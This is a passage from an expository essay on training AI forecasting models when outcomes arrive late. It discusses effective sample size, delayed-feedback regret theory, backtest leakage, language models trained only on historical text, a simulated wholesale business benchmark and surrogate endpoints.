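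If the developer started a new batch of forecasts every month, outcomes would arrive monthly after the first two years, and the developer could update the model each time. But each outcome would concern a forecast made two years earlier, and the developer would still wait two years to see the effect of any correction.

Repeated correction matters most when a model's output affects what happens. If a bank's corrected model approves applicants whom the old model refused, the bank has no repayment records for them and must wait again to see whether they repay. With a two-year lag, it can complete only five such rounds in ten years, however many loans it makes. Premise 3 is therefore true of actions when a model needs many corrections of this kind. For forecasts, whether the premise is true depends on how much the model can learn from one large batch.

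### How much 5,120 outcomes can teach

A single outcome is a poor guide for training. If the event happens, the algorithm reinforces whichever of the model's four answers gave the highest probability, even if it was overconfident. Over many questions, events that happen and events that don't should push the probabilities in opposite directions and leave them about right. This works less well when the outcomes share a cause. In a recession, thousands of borrowers may default, and nearly all of those outcomes push the probabilities up.

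Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent outcomes that would give an equally precise average. Suppose there are *n* outcomes, each with variance *v*, and the average correlation between pairs of them is *r*. The variance of their average is

(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* independent outcomes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

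effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 5,120 questions and an average correlation of 0.05, the divisor is about 257, so the batch carries about as much information as 20 independent questions. Asking more questions hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Average correlation | 500 questions | 5,120 questions | 50,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5,120 | 50,000 |
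| 0.001 | 334 | 837 | 980 |
| 0.01 | 83 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 | 20 |

The 0.05 is only an illustration. Turtel and colleagues do not report how strongly their outcomes were correlated with each other. Their forecast dates ran from July 2024 to January 2025, and the questions covered politics, economics and companies, so the correlation may have been low. Correlation is probably higher among outcomes that are years away. Tomorrow's temperature in Dallas has little to do with tomorrow's court ruling in Paris, but a war or a financial crisis can affect a large share of the economic and political questions that resolve two years from now.

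Developers can reduce the problem by choosing questions from unrelated fields. If the 5,120 questions formed 64 unrelated groups of 80, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the effective sample size would be 5,120/(1 + 79 × 0.3), or about 207. Spreading the forecast dates over many years would also help, but it would reintroduce some of the delay.

The formula applies to averages, such as the overall default rate, and underestimates how much a model can learn about differences between questions. If a recession raises every borrower's risk by the same amount, the increase cancels out when the bank compares one borrower with another. From thousands of loans in one recession, a model could learn a good deal about which borrowers are riskier, but very little about how often recessions occur. A large batch can make premise 3 false for the ranking of borrowers but leave it largely true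 for the general level of risk.

### A training loop with a one-day lag

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits for real outcomes every day. It collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on 18 April. A language model removes unsuitable questions, leaving about 2,047 a day on average. The system then selects 500 so that no subject dominates and few questions are alike.

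At 20:00, the model in training receives the questions. It must search the web at least once before it gives a probability, and the system saves its searches and its answer. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the weights. The reward is the negative Brier score, or −1 if the model gives no valid probability.

On average over five days, the system could not retrieve an outcome for 35.65% of the questions, because some websites had not yet published the result and organisers had postponed or cancelled some events. Han and colleagues discard these questions, which leaves about 320 of the 500. They use batches of 32, so one evening's outcomes are probably enough for about ten updates. The loop therefore runs one round a day, and each round uses hundreds of outcomes.

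Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days and saved a copy of each model after every day. They tested the original models and all the saved copies on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration (how closely a model's probabilities match how often events happen) generally improved from day to day. The trained models also beat their original versions in a separate five-day test of up to 50 questions a day, including multiple-choice and numerical questions. In some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

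These results are good evidence that a model can learn from outcomes that arrive one day later. They do not show that waiting for fresh outcomes has any advantage, because Han and colleagues did not compare their loop with training on a similar number of older questions. Some of the gain may come from learning how often questions of these types resolve "yes". The models could also search prediction markets, so they may have learned to look up the odds there. Han and colleagues leave the effect of these markets as an open problem.

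Discarding questions favours events that resolve quickly. The system's questions cover only events expected to resolve the next day, and it drops any question whose outcome arrives later. A model that is bad at judging which events organisers will postpone may never lose reward for it.

The effect would be much worse with distant deadlines. Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions, each about whether a different event will happen within two years, and the correct probability for each is 40%. After six months, ten of the events have happened. The other 90 questions are still open, because nobody can answer "no" before the deadline. If the developer trained on the ten and discarded the 90, every training example would have the outcome "yes", and the model would learn to give probabilities close to 100%.

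Han and colleagues list longer delays as a limitation. In their separate test, they allow an extra day for the outcomes to appear. A training system could keep unresolved questions and the model's answers, then fill in the rewards when the outcomes arrived. But after two years, the current weights would be very different from those that produced the saved answers, and importance weighting works badly for long answers from dissimilar models. The current model could answer the questions again only if the developer had saved enough of the web from the original forecast date for it to search.

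### What delay costs in theory

Online learning theory is about a learner that makes many choices in a row and improves as the results come in. The usual measure of failure is regret, which is the total reward from always making the best single choice minus the reward the learner earned. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that late results increase regret by an amount that depends on whether the setting is stochastic or adversarial. In a stochastic setting, each choice has fixed odds, as with repeated throws of the same die. In an adversarial setting, the results can follow any pattern, including one designed to mislead the learner.

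When the odds are fixed, delay adds a limited amount to the regret. All results of the same choice are equally informative, so the learner can use whichever have arrived. The added regret comes only from the poor choices the learner keeps making while it waits for results that show they are poor.

In an adversarial setting, delay multiplies the regret. Joulani and colleagues propose running several copies of the learner. If results come two rounds late, three copies take turns, so each receives the result of its last choice before it chooses again. But each copy learns from only a third of the results. When the learner receives the results of every option, including those it didn't choose, no method can avoid the multiplication in the worst case. The best option might change about as often as results arrive, so that each result would describe conditions that had just ended.

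*Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives the regret over *T* rounds when feedback is delayed by *τ* rounds. It is of the order of √*T* + *τ* in the stochastic setting and √(*τT*) in the adversarial one. The next table uses a delay of 100 rounds and leaves out constant factors, so its entries are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

| Rounds | No delay | Delay, stochastic | Delay, adversarial |
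|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10,000 |

With fixed odds, the delay doubles regret over 10,000 rounds but raises it by only a tenth over a million. In the adversarial setting, the delay makes regret ten times as high in both cases.

Joulani and colleagues could not prove that this added regret was unavoidable for a learner that sees only the results of its own choices, as a bank does with loans. Other researchers have since proved lower limits on the regret. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that comes close to those limits in both settings without knowing in advance which one it faces. The algorithm starts by assuming that the odds are fixed and gradually narrows its focus to the choices that do well. It still tries the others occasionally,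 and if their results improve enough, it switches to a method for the adversarial setting. As before, the regret added by delay grows with the number of rounds only in the adversarial setting, where it now grows more slowly than with the 2013 method.

In this theory, each decision is a round. If a bank decides 50 mortgage applications a day and each result takes two years, it makes 36,500 decisions before the first result arrives, which is a tenth of the 365,000 it makes over twenty years. A model version that served the bank for 495 days would make 24,750 decisions, all before any of their results arrived. The bank can still benefit in the long run if it passes the results on to later versions.

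Lending does not fit either setting exactly. Interest rates and house prices change, so the odds are not fixed, but nobody arranges them to mislead the bank. The stochastic result also assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to the outcome. This is false for mortgages, because a borrower can default in the first year, while full repayment may take thirty years.

### Training cost and effective horizon length

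Slow feedback might also increase the computation that training needs. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this claim in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI model that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Filan (2021) interviewed her about the report in *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

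In Cotra's account, the effective horizon length is how long a model has to act before it finds out whether it succeeded. That whole period counts as one data point. For a model that predicts text, a data point can be a single word. For one that plays the strategy game StarCraft, it can be a ten-minute game. A larger model needs more data points, and the cost of training is then roughly

computation per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

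A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so with the same model and number of data points, year-long tasks would need about 31.5 million times as much computation as one-second tasks. Cotra's three estimates for a model roughly the size of the human brain ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ arithmetic operations, mainly because she did not know what would count as a data point.

A forecast with a long horizon can still have a short effective horizon length in Cotra's sense, because the wait for the outcome does not add to the computation that training requires. A model might spend one minute of computation on a forecast about 2034, even though the outcome takes years to arrive. An AI agent that runs a business for a year before anyone can judge the result needs a year of both computation and waiting.

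Cotra also distinguished long tasks from noisy feedback. If an image-recognition model learned only half the time whether it was right, it would need more images, but it could process them in parallel. Her example was training on 100 million data points in 1,000 training steps of 100,000 each. To make coffee, however, a model has to complete several actions in order before there is any coffee to judge. A developer can shorten the wait by rewarding each correct action.

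A common reply to the claim about how much training long tasks need is that most of them give plenty of early feedback to anyone who knows what to look for. A programmer who spends six months on an application can test each part on the day they write it. Long-term planning consists largely of short tasks, such as comparing two options. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an online forum post, also disputes the multiplier for horizon length, though it treats data requirements as more likely than not to grow in proportion to model size. The reply is less convincing when early signs are unreliable, as when a borrower makes the first twelve payments on time but defaults in the third year.

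In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested the effect of horizon length in a simple experiment. A model labelled images of handwritten digits and received a reward immediately after each correct label. To imitate a longer task, they made the training algorithm also credit each label with later rewards, over horizons of 1 to 256 steps. The images were unrelated to each other, so these later rewards added only noise.

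A longer horizon mostly multiplied the amount of data needed by a constant and had little effect on how fast that amount grew with model size. The amount had a fixed part, which came from the difficulty of the task, and a part that grew with the horizon, so the total was not proportional to the horizon. If the fixed part were 100 units and each step of the horizon added one, a horizon of 256 would need 356 units, only about 3.5 times the 101 units needed for a horizon of 1. This supports a weaker version of Cotra's claim. The model received a reward after every correct label, so the experiment did not test rare or late rewards.

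Cotra forecast that such AI would arrive around the 2050s, which many forecasters now think is too late. This is not strong evidence against her claim about horizon length. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to her estimate of progress in training methods, which she put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. Her assumptions about horizon length made little difference to the date because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out.

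Measurements of AI performance are more direct evidence that models can learn long tasks. The research organisation METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which its *Time horizon limitations* (2026) defines as the amount of continuous human labour that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. A review of this research, emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

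The increase from seconds to hours fits the reply that long tasks give early feedback, since developers can test software as soon as a model has written it, but it is little evidence about outcomes that take years. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the estimates rest on about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Models also usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. A model that did a month of programming in an afternoon could receive its reward the same day, but a bank using a faster model would still wait just as long to learn whether a borrower repays.

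## Training on long-term outcomes that are already known

Premise 4 is that outcomes we already know cannot substitute for those that arrive after a model has been replaced. At first, this seems the weakest of the five premises, because many known outcomes took ten years to arrive. A bank can check today whether the loans it made in 2016 were repaid. A developer can write questions that someone might have asked in 2016 about 2026 and score a model's answers immediately.

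Forecasters call it a backtest when a model predicts past events using only information from before they happened. The model must not already know the outcomes, which is easy to ensure when they take weeks to arrive and very hard when they take ten years.

### How a model learns from a backtest

The 160-update training run by Turtel and colleagues was a backtest in which Qwen3-32B, an open model, received rewards based on its forecasts. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving each probability and could not read articles time-stamped after the forecast date.

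A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then determined whether the event had happened. This resolver had access to later articles but not to the forecasts, and its weights stayed fixed. Its mistakes therefore added noise to the rewards, but the model in training could not learn to influence its judgments. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that the resolver could not answer with high confidence.

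For each question, the algorithm averaged the log scores of the model's four answers and subtracted that average from each score. It then updated the weights to make the reasoning behind above-average answers more probable and the reasoning behind below-average answers less probable. The next table shows this calculation for an invented question.

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Compared with the average | Reward if it doesn't happen | Compared with the average |
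|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.20 | −0.55 | −0.36 | +0.54 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.04 | −0.69 | +0.20 |
| 60% | −0.51 | +0.15 | −0.92 | −0.02 |
| 80% | −0.22 | +0.43 | −1.61 | −0.72 |

When an event is a surprise, all four rewards are low. If the algorithm didn't subtract their average, it would discourage even the best of the four answers.

Turtel and colleagues tested the trained model on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The untrained model did barely better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, and taking the median of seven of its answers only improved its score to 0.239. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times its size and scored 0.211.

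The comparison is fair only if Qwen3-32B's original training text did not cover the events. Turtel and colleagues state that all the training events came after the model's knowledge cutoff. But Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that the developer has never published a cutoff. When they asked Qwen3 models for the date, the models gave inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The developer released the weights in April 2025, and the test forecasts start on 1 February 2025, so the original training text could in principle have covered some of the test events. This probably does not explain the improvement, because the untrained model had the same knowledge and still scored 0.247, although the training may have taught it to use that knowledge better.

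### Why a ten-year backtest needs a ten-year-old cutoff

To see what happens when horizons are longer than the few weeks in that run, let *N* be today's date, *K* the model's knowledge cutoff, *t* the forecast date and *h* the feedback lag. The outcome must already be known, so *t* + *h* ≤ *N*. The model must know nothing from after the forecast date, so *K* ≤ *t*. Together these give

*K* ≤ *N* − *h*

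The time since the model's training cutoff must be at least as long as the lag between prediction and outcome. A cutoff before the outcome is not enough. Suppose a model with a cutoff of January 2025 receives only articles from before January 2016 and must predict something about January 2026. Its weights still contain information from nine of the ten years in between, so it is making a one-year forecast.

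The limit is stricter if the developer also wants to test the trained model. Training on outcomes from 2016 gives a model information about the world in 2016, so a clean test has to start after the last training outcome and run for another ten years. The condition becomes *K* ≤ *N* − 2*h*. The next table gives both limits for a developer working in December 2026.

| Feedback lag | Latest cutoff for training | Latest cutoff for training and a clean test | Models that meet the first limit |
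|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | November 2026 | October 2026 | Almost all current models |
| 2 years | December 2024 | December 2022 | Llama 2 and other models released by mid-2024 |
| 10 years | December 2016 | December 2006 | Small models trained on old text for this purpose |

For one-month forecasts, premise 4 is false, and Turtel and colleagues' result is the evidence. For two-year forecasts, a developer has to use a model with a training cutoff at least two years old, and so gives up the last two years of progress in AI models. If the cutoff is exactly as old as the forecast is long, only one forecast date is possible, so a developer who wants questions from many different months needs an older cutoff.

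A model's training data may also include information from after its official cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as the only strict limit and suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the official cutoff.

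Telling a current model to answer as if it were 2016 would be the easiest workaround, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the link between that knowledge and the question is only causal. A model trained on text about the pandemic might predict that airline shares would fall by 2020 without recalling the pandemic. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), researchers asked leading models to write as people of the early twentieth century. The results were unconvincing, and up to 20% of the texts from some models contained a disclaimer, for example that the writer was not familiar with something as of 1914.

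Training a model on questions it can answer without forecasting may even make it a worse forecaster. Chandak and colleagues used language models to write questions from news articles, and some of the questions revealed their answers. When they trained a model without removing those clues, its forecasting got worse, possibly because it had learned to look for shortcuts. A current model that recalled the outcomes of 2016 would have a similar shortcut on every question.

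### Language models that have read only old text

The remaining option is to train a model from scratch on text from before the forecast date. Several groups have done this, mostly to study history. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights and a cutoff at the end of 1930, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens. Ranke-4B, from a group at the University of Zurich, is a family of models with 4 billion weights each. Their cutoffs are in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to the developer news site daily.dev.

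Luo and colleagues gave several of these models the same tests. The science column in the next table shows the share of easy school science questions each model got right before any training in conversation. Random guessing would get about 25% right. The last two columns show how many historical events the conversational versions described correctly, whether or not they gave the right year.

| Model | Text up to | Weights | Science questions | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
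|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Talkie has more than three times as many weights as Qwen3-4B but answers far fewer science questions correctly. Some of the difference comes from the tests, which use modern language and topics. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with talkie's design on modern web text, using the same amount of computation. It did better than talkie, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scans explain part of the rest. Old text has to be transcribed from paper, and for the same computation, a model trained on ordinary machine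 transcriptions gets only 30% of the benefit of training on human ones. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

The last column is weak evidence that the training text contained no later material, because a model that can describe only a fifth of the events before its cutoff would probably also fail to describe most later events that had slipped in. Both groups found such material. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, and it also has some knowledge of the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM knew of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and series that the library catalogue dated by their first volume, which let volumes from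 after 1913 pass the filter. These cases show that training on period text does not guarantee freedom from anachronism, although *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* describes it as the only method that does.

Later training adds further modern influence. A model that has only read old books does not follow instructions well, so Levine and colleagues trained talkie further with reinforcement learning, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers. After this training, an earlier version wrote in the list format of modern websites. Luo and colleagues kept modern influence lower by building their example answers almost entirely from words in a historical source passage. The version of their model in the table above, trained on about 288,000 such examples, did not differ significantly from talkie on three of four measures of following instructions. A version trained on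 1,030 examples did significantly worse on all four.

The evidence on forecasting is indirect so far. Levine and colleagues measured the probability that talkie gave to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. The probability fell for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar fall in other historical models, while the probability from a modern model stayed flat. A low probability may mean that the event itself was unlikely given what the model had learned, or only that the description contains unfamiliar words such as "television". Neither group reports Brier scores for forecasts ten or twenty years ahead, although Levine and colleagues plan to measure how accuracy declines with the forecast horizon.

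For ten-year questions about the present, a cutoff of 1930 is much earlier than necessary. Luo and colleagues mention families of models, built mainly for financial research, with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024. These use about 100 billion tokens for each year, and the largest has 4 billion weights. A company with more money could train a larger one on web pages saved before 2017. Levine and colleagues estimate that even text from before 1931 could supply more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

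Even if a model with a 2016 cutoff learned to make good ten-year forecasts, the developer could not copy that skill into a current model, which has different weights and already knows the answers to the training questions. The developer could learn which rewards and kinds of question work at long horizons, and use that knowledge to train the next model. For ten-year forecasts of public events, premise 4 is therefore close to true at present, though a developer could weaken it by paying for a large model with an old cutoff.

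### How answers get into a backtest

Leakage is information from after the forecast date that reaches the model in a backtest. It can come from training text, but Paleka and colleagues found that the choice of questions can also give answers away. For example, someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A model given the information that the backtest is taking place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have confirmed it yet. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues (2024), and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues (2025), can be answered without forecasting for reasons like this.

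The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. For ten-year questions, this means waiting the full ten years, even when the event happened in the first year.

Questions that developers write afterwards can instead be too specific, because news reports mostly cover things that happened, often in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. They judged over 90% of the questions in the dataset containing this one to be too specific in this way, and simple classifiers could reach more than 80% accuracy on the dataset.

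Chandak and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking for names and places instead of "yes" or "no". They produced 52,183 questions from about 248,000 articles. One language model wrote the questions, and another rejected unclear ones and rewrote any that hinted at the answer. Training on the fully filtered questions made the forecasting model more accurate than training on questions with only the hints removed, which took three times as much data and computation to reach the same performance. The questions can still reveal some information. For example, asking who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025 implies that parliament will probably confirm someone by then.

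Search engines are another source of leakage. Their date filters are unreliable because websites update old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Page rankings can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became internationally known only with the pandemic. Turtel and colleagues relied on publishers' timestamps, so an updated article could have passed their filter.

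Chandak and colleagues later used different defences. They searched monthly snapshots of news, which nobody can update afterwards, and ended the search a month before each question resolved. Their final test used events from May to August 2025, after the release of the Qwen3 weights.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let the model search the live web during training so that it would learn how to search. Their 2,113 training questions came from the prediction market Polymarket. Forecast dates were 7 to 90 days before resolution, and all dates were later than the base model's release. Before the model sees a page, one filter blocks prediction markets and their copies, a second removes pages and lines with dates after the forecast date, and a third, the language model Claude Haiku, judges whether the page reveals the outcome. These filters check what pages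 contain, so they cannot correct search rankings that reflect later events.

On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better), and Claude Opus 4.5, which cost about twenty times as much, scored 0.256. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25, and the market's own prices scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues still present the result as a win over the leading models they tested. The questions were hard because they kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%. Training did improve the model's calibration, reducing the average error from 0.185 to 0.128.

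Strict filters may have kept useful evidence from the model. In one recorded run, the question was whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The filters rejected the first two pages the model tried to open, including a Wikipedia article about the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal eight years earlier. In a ten-year backtest, people would have had ten years to update each page, so the filters would have to be even stricter.

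Training can also leak answers from one question to another. If a model trains on the result of an election and then on a question about that year's primaries, the result helps it answer the second question. Ordering the questions by date removes this problem, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it teaches the model to predict only over shorter horizons. Suppose a model trains on forecasts from 2006 about 2016 and then on forecasts from 2007 about 2017. The first set teaches it something about 2016, so the second set partly tests whether it can predict what changes between 2016 and 2017.

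### Records that no model has read

The cutoff limit applies to events that people write about. A web-trained language model's training data almost certainly includes who won the 2016 US presidential election, but not whether a particular bank customer repaid a mortgage, because that record is private. The bank can therefore give a current model a mortgage application from 2006 and have it estimate the probability of default without having seen the outcome.

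The model's training data includes the 2008 financial crisis, so it may give every American application from 2006 a high probability of default. That could earn it a good score that doesn't measure how well it predicts defaults on loans made in 2026. The bank can reduce this problem by comparing borrowers only with others who applied in the same month. The crisis raised the risk for all of them, so information about it helps the model less in ranking them. It still helps somewhat, for example if the training data shows which cities had the largest falls in house prices.

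The Norwegian mammograms that Larsen and colleagues used are a similar archive. A program that scores images isn't trained on news, so its developer only needs to keep the test patients out of the training data. An ordinary statistical model of loan defaults also uses no news, only the columns in the bank's table. A bank could fit such a model to thirty years of mortgages without any risk that it had already been trained on text about the outcomes.

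Premise 4 is largely false for private outcomes, at least when the task is to rank cases and the bank or hospital has kept the records. The old problem with actions remains, because the bank knows the outcomes only for applicants it approved.

### Long-term outcomes from a simulator

A developer can also get slow outcomes quickly by simulating them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents SMB Bench, a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler. A model runs the buying desk for 90 simulated days. Each morning it starts a new conversation with only its own notes and the business records. It then orders stock from suppliers and decides which restaurant and catering customers to protect from shortages.

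The simulator contains several delayed effects. If the model delivers too little to a customer, the customer orders less in the following weeks. In some of the tests, the business loses two-thirds of a customer's orders after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short. The records don't include sales missed because shelves were empty. The model can cover a shortage by buying locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price, but this uses up cash it will need later. Bansal and colleagues created six businesses and ran each in three versions: a normal one, one in which customers react to shortages, and one in which the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The first day's records are identical in all three.

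Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. The best, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, and a program that followed expert practice made $10,795. The models often noticed a delayed effect without acting on it. In 323 quarters when customers reacted to shortages, the models linked falling orders to their own short deliveries in their notes or reasoning 21.4% of the time. They both made this link and protected all the customers within three days only 3.7% of the time.

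The simulator can return to any morning and continue from there with a different decision and the same random events. This shows what would have happened under the other decision, which can't be learned from real records. For example, a lender's records don't show whether a borrower would have repaid a smaller loan. Bansal and colleagues used this method on cases in which a model had written that it should order more stock but hadn't done so. When they replayed the quarter with the extra orders, the result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

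They also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with these replays. They restored an earlier run by a leading model to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and the model in training then played the rest of the quarter four times. It received a reward of 1 each time it finished with more profit than the earlier run, and 0 otherwise. They had previously trained another model to copy 65,235 recorded actions from profitable runs, but in 17 of 24 trials that model stopped early because of errors such as badly formed commands.

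The trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter on a business that played no part in training, while the untrained model lost $5,984. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. The change in behaviour was clearer. The trained model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times a quarter, compared with 5.8 for the untrained model, and it lost more than $10,000 in one of its twelve quarters, compared with three for the untrained model. But training had only four updates, and each practice run covered at most the last 30 days, so the model never practised a whole quarter.

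These outcomes arrive quickly because Bansal and colleagues wrote the rules that produce them. They took hourly demand, price differences and shelf lives from public data and asked wholesalers to check the workflow. They devised the rule for how customers react to shortages themselves, and it largely determines how much it is worth to protect customers from shortages. In normal quarters, when customers did not react, the trained model constantly protected them anyway, which contributed to a loss of $3,557, while GPT-6 Astra made a profit of $5,218. If real restaurants tolerate a few short deliveries, the behaviour that training reinforced would lose money.

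A simulator can therefore show whether a model can detect and handle a given kind of delay, but not whether that delay exists in the world or how strong it is. Bansal and colleagues kept only 18 of the 42 tasks they first considered, choosing those in which ignoring the delayed effect did measurable damage, so their results don't show how often such effects matter in a real business.

Checking a simulator's rules requires comparing them with real outcomes, as Hausfather and colleagues did with old climate projections. A wholesaler could do this in a few months. A bank that simulated thirty-year mortgages would have to take its rules about unemployment and default from records of old loans, and its simulator would be no more reliable than those records.

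### Whether patterns from past decades still hold

All these methods rely on the assumption that the next decade will resemble past ones. The safest way to check it is to train a model on one decade and test it on another. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date, because one big event can decide many questions at once. For example, a forecaster who guessed the winner of the 2024 US election and based every other answer on that guess had about an even chance of scoring very well.

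Ten-year questions give a developer who starts in 2006 only two separate decades to train on. A model that happened to expect a housing crash would do very well in the first, even if its judgement was otherwise poor. Starting in 1913 gives eleven decades, but the early ones predate credit scores and modern central banking, and the developer would need a new model with a later training cutoff for each decade.

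Changes in language also affect test results. Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in the prose of the 1800s. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while that of TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The tasks were still about cooking, fishing and family life, so period style accounted for much of the apparent difference in reasoning. When a model trained on old text fails on questions about the 2020s, the unfamiliar style of the questions may be the reason.

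Some patterns are likely to last longer than others. Borrowers whose repayments take up most of their income are at greater risk of default in almost any economy, while the effect of a rise in interest rates depends on how many borrowers have fixed rates, a share that lenders and governments can change. If a bank found that the same traits predicted default within ten years for loans made in 1996, 2006 and 2016, it would have good reason to use them for loans made in 2026. If the predictive traits had changed each time, the old loans would be a poor basis for training, and the bank would have to rely on newer loans whose final outcomes it did not yet know.

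## Short-term measures as substitutes for long-term outcomes

A bank knows which of its 2024 mortgage borrowers paid on time in their first year, but not yet which will repay in full. If it judges the loans by first-year payments, it is using a surrogate, a short-term result that substitutes for a long-term one. Premise 5 is that developers depend on short-term signals like this, and that nobody has checked how valid those signals are at long horizons. Medical statisticians, economists and online companies have compared surrogates with the outcomes they replace, so the premise is easier to test for surrogates than for signals that depend on someone's judgement, such as a user's approval of an answer or a later forecast.

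### When a short-term measure is a valid surrogate

A surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a comparison of treatments on the surrogate must be a valid test of whether treatment is associated with the true outcome at all. In practice, the main requirement is that once we know a person's surrogate, learning which treatment they received does not help us predict their outcome:

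P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Here *Y* is the long-term outcome, *S* the surrogate and *W* the treatment. For example, if tumour size is a valid surrogate for survival, patients whose tumours have shrunk to the same size must have the same chance of surviving, whichever drug they took. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's working criteria are hard to verify and match his definition only for yes-or-no outcomes.

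A single measure can easily miss part of a treatment's effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several measures into one prediction:

surrogate index = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]

The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome *Y* among people with the same short-term measures *S* and the same background facts *X*, such as age and past income. The method needs two data sets. The older one contains *S*, *X* and *Y*, but need not record who received the treatment. The newer one comes from an experiment and contains *S*, *X* and whether each person received the treatment, *W*, but not yet *Y*. Researchers estimate the index from the older data and calculate it for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the treatment group's average index minus the control group's. In the simplest version, they multiply the treatment's effect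 on each short-term measure by a weight learned from the older data, and add up the results.

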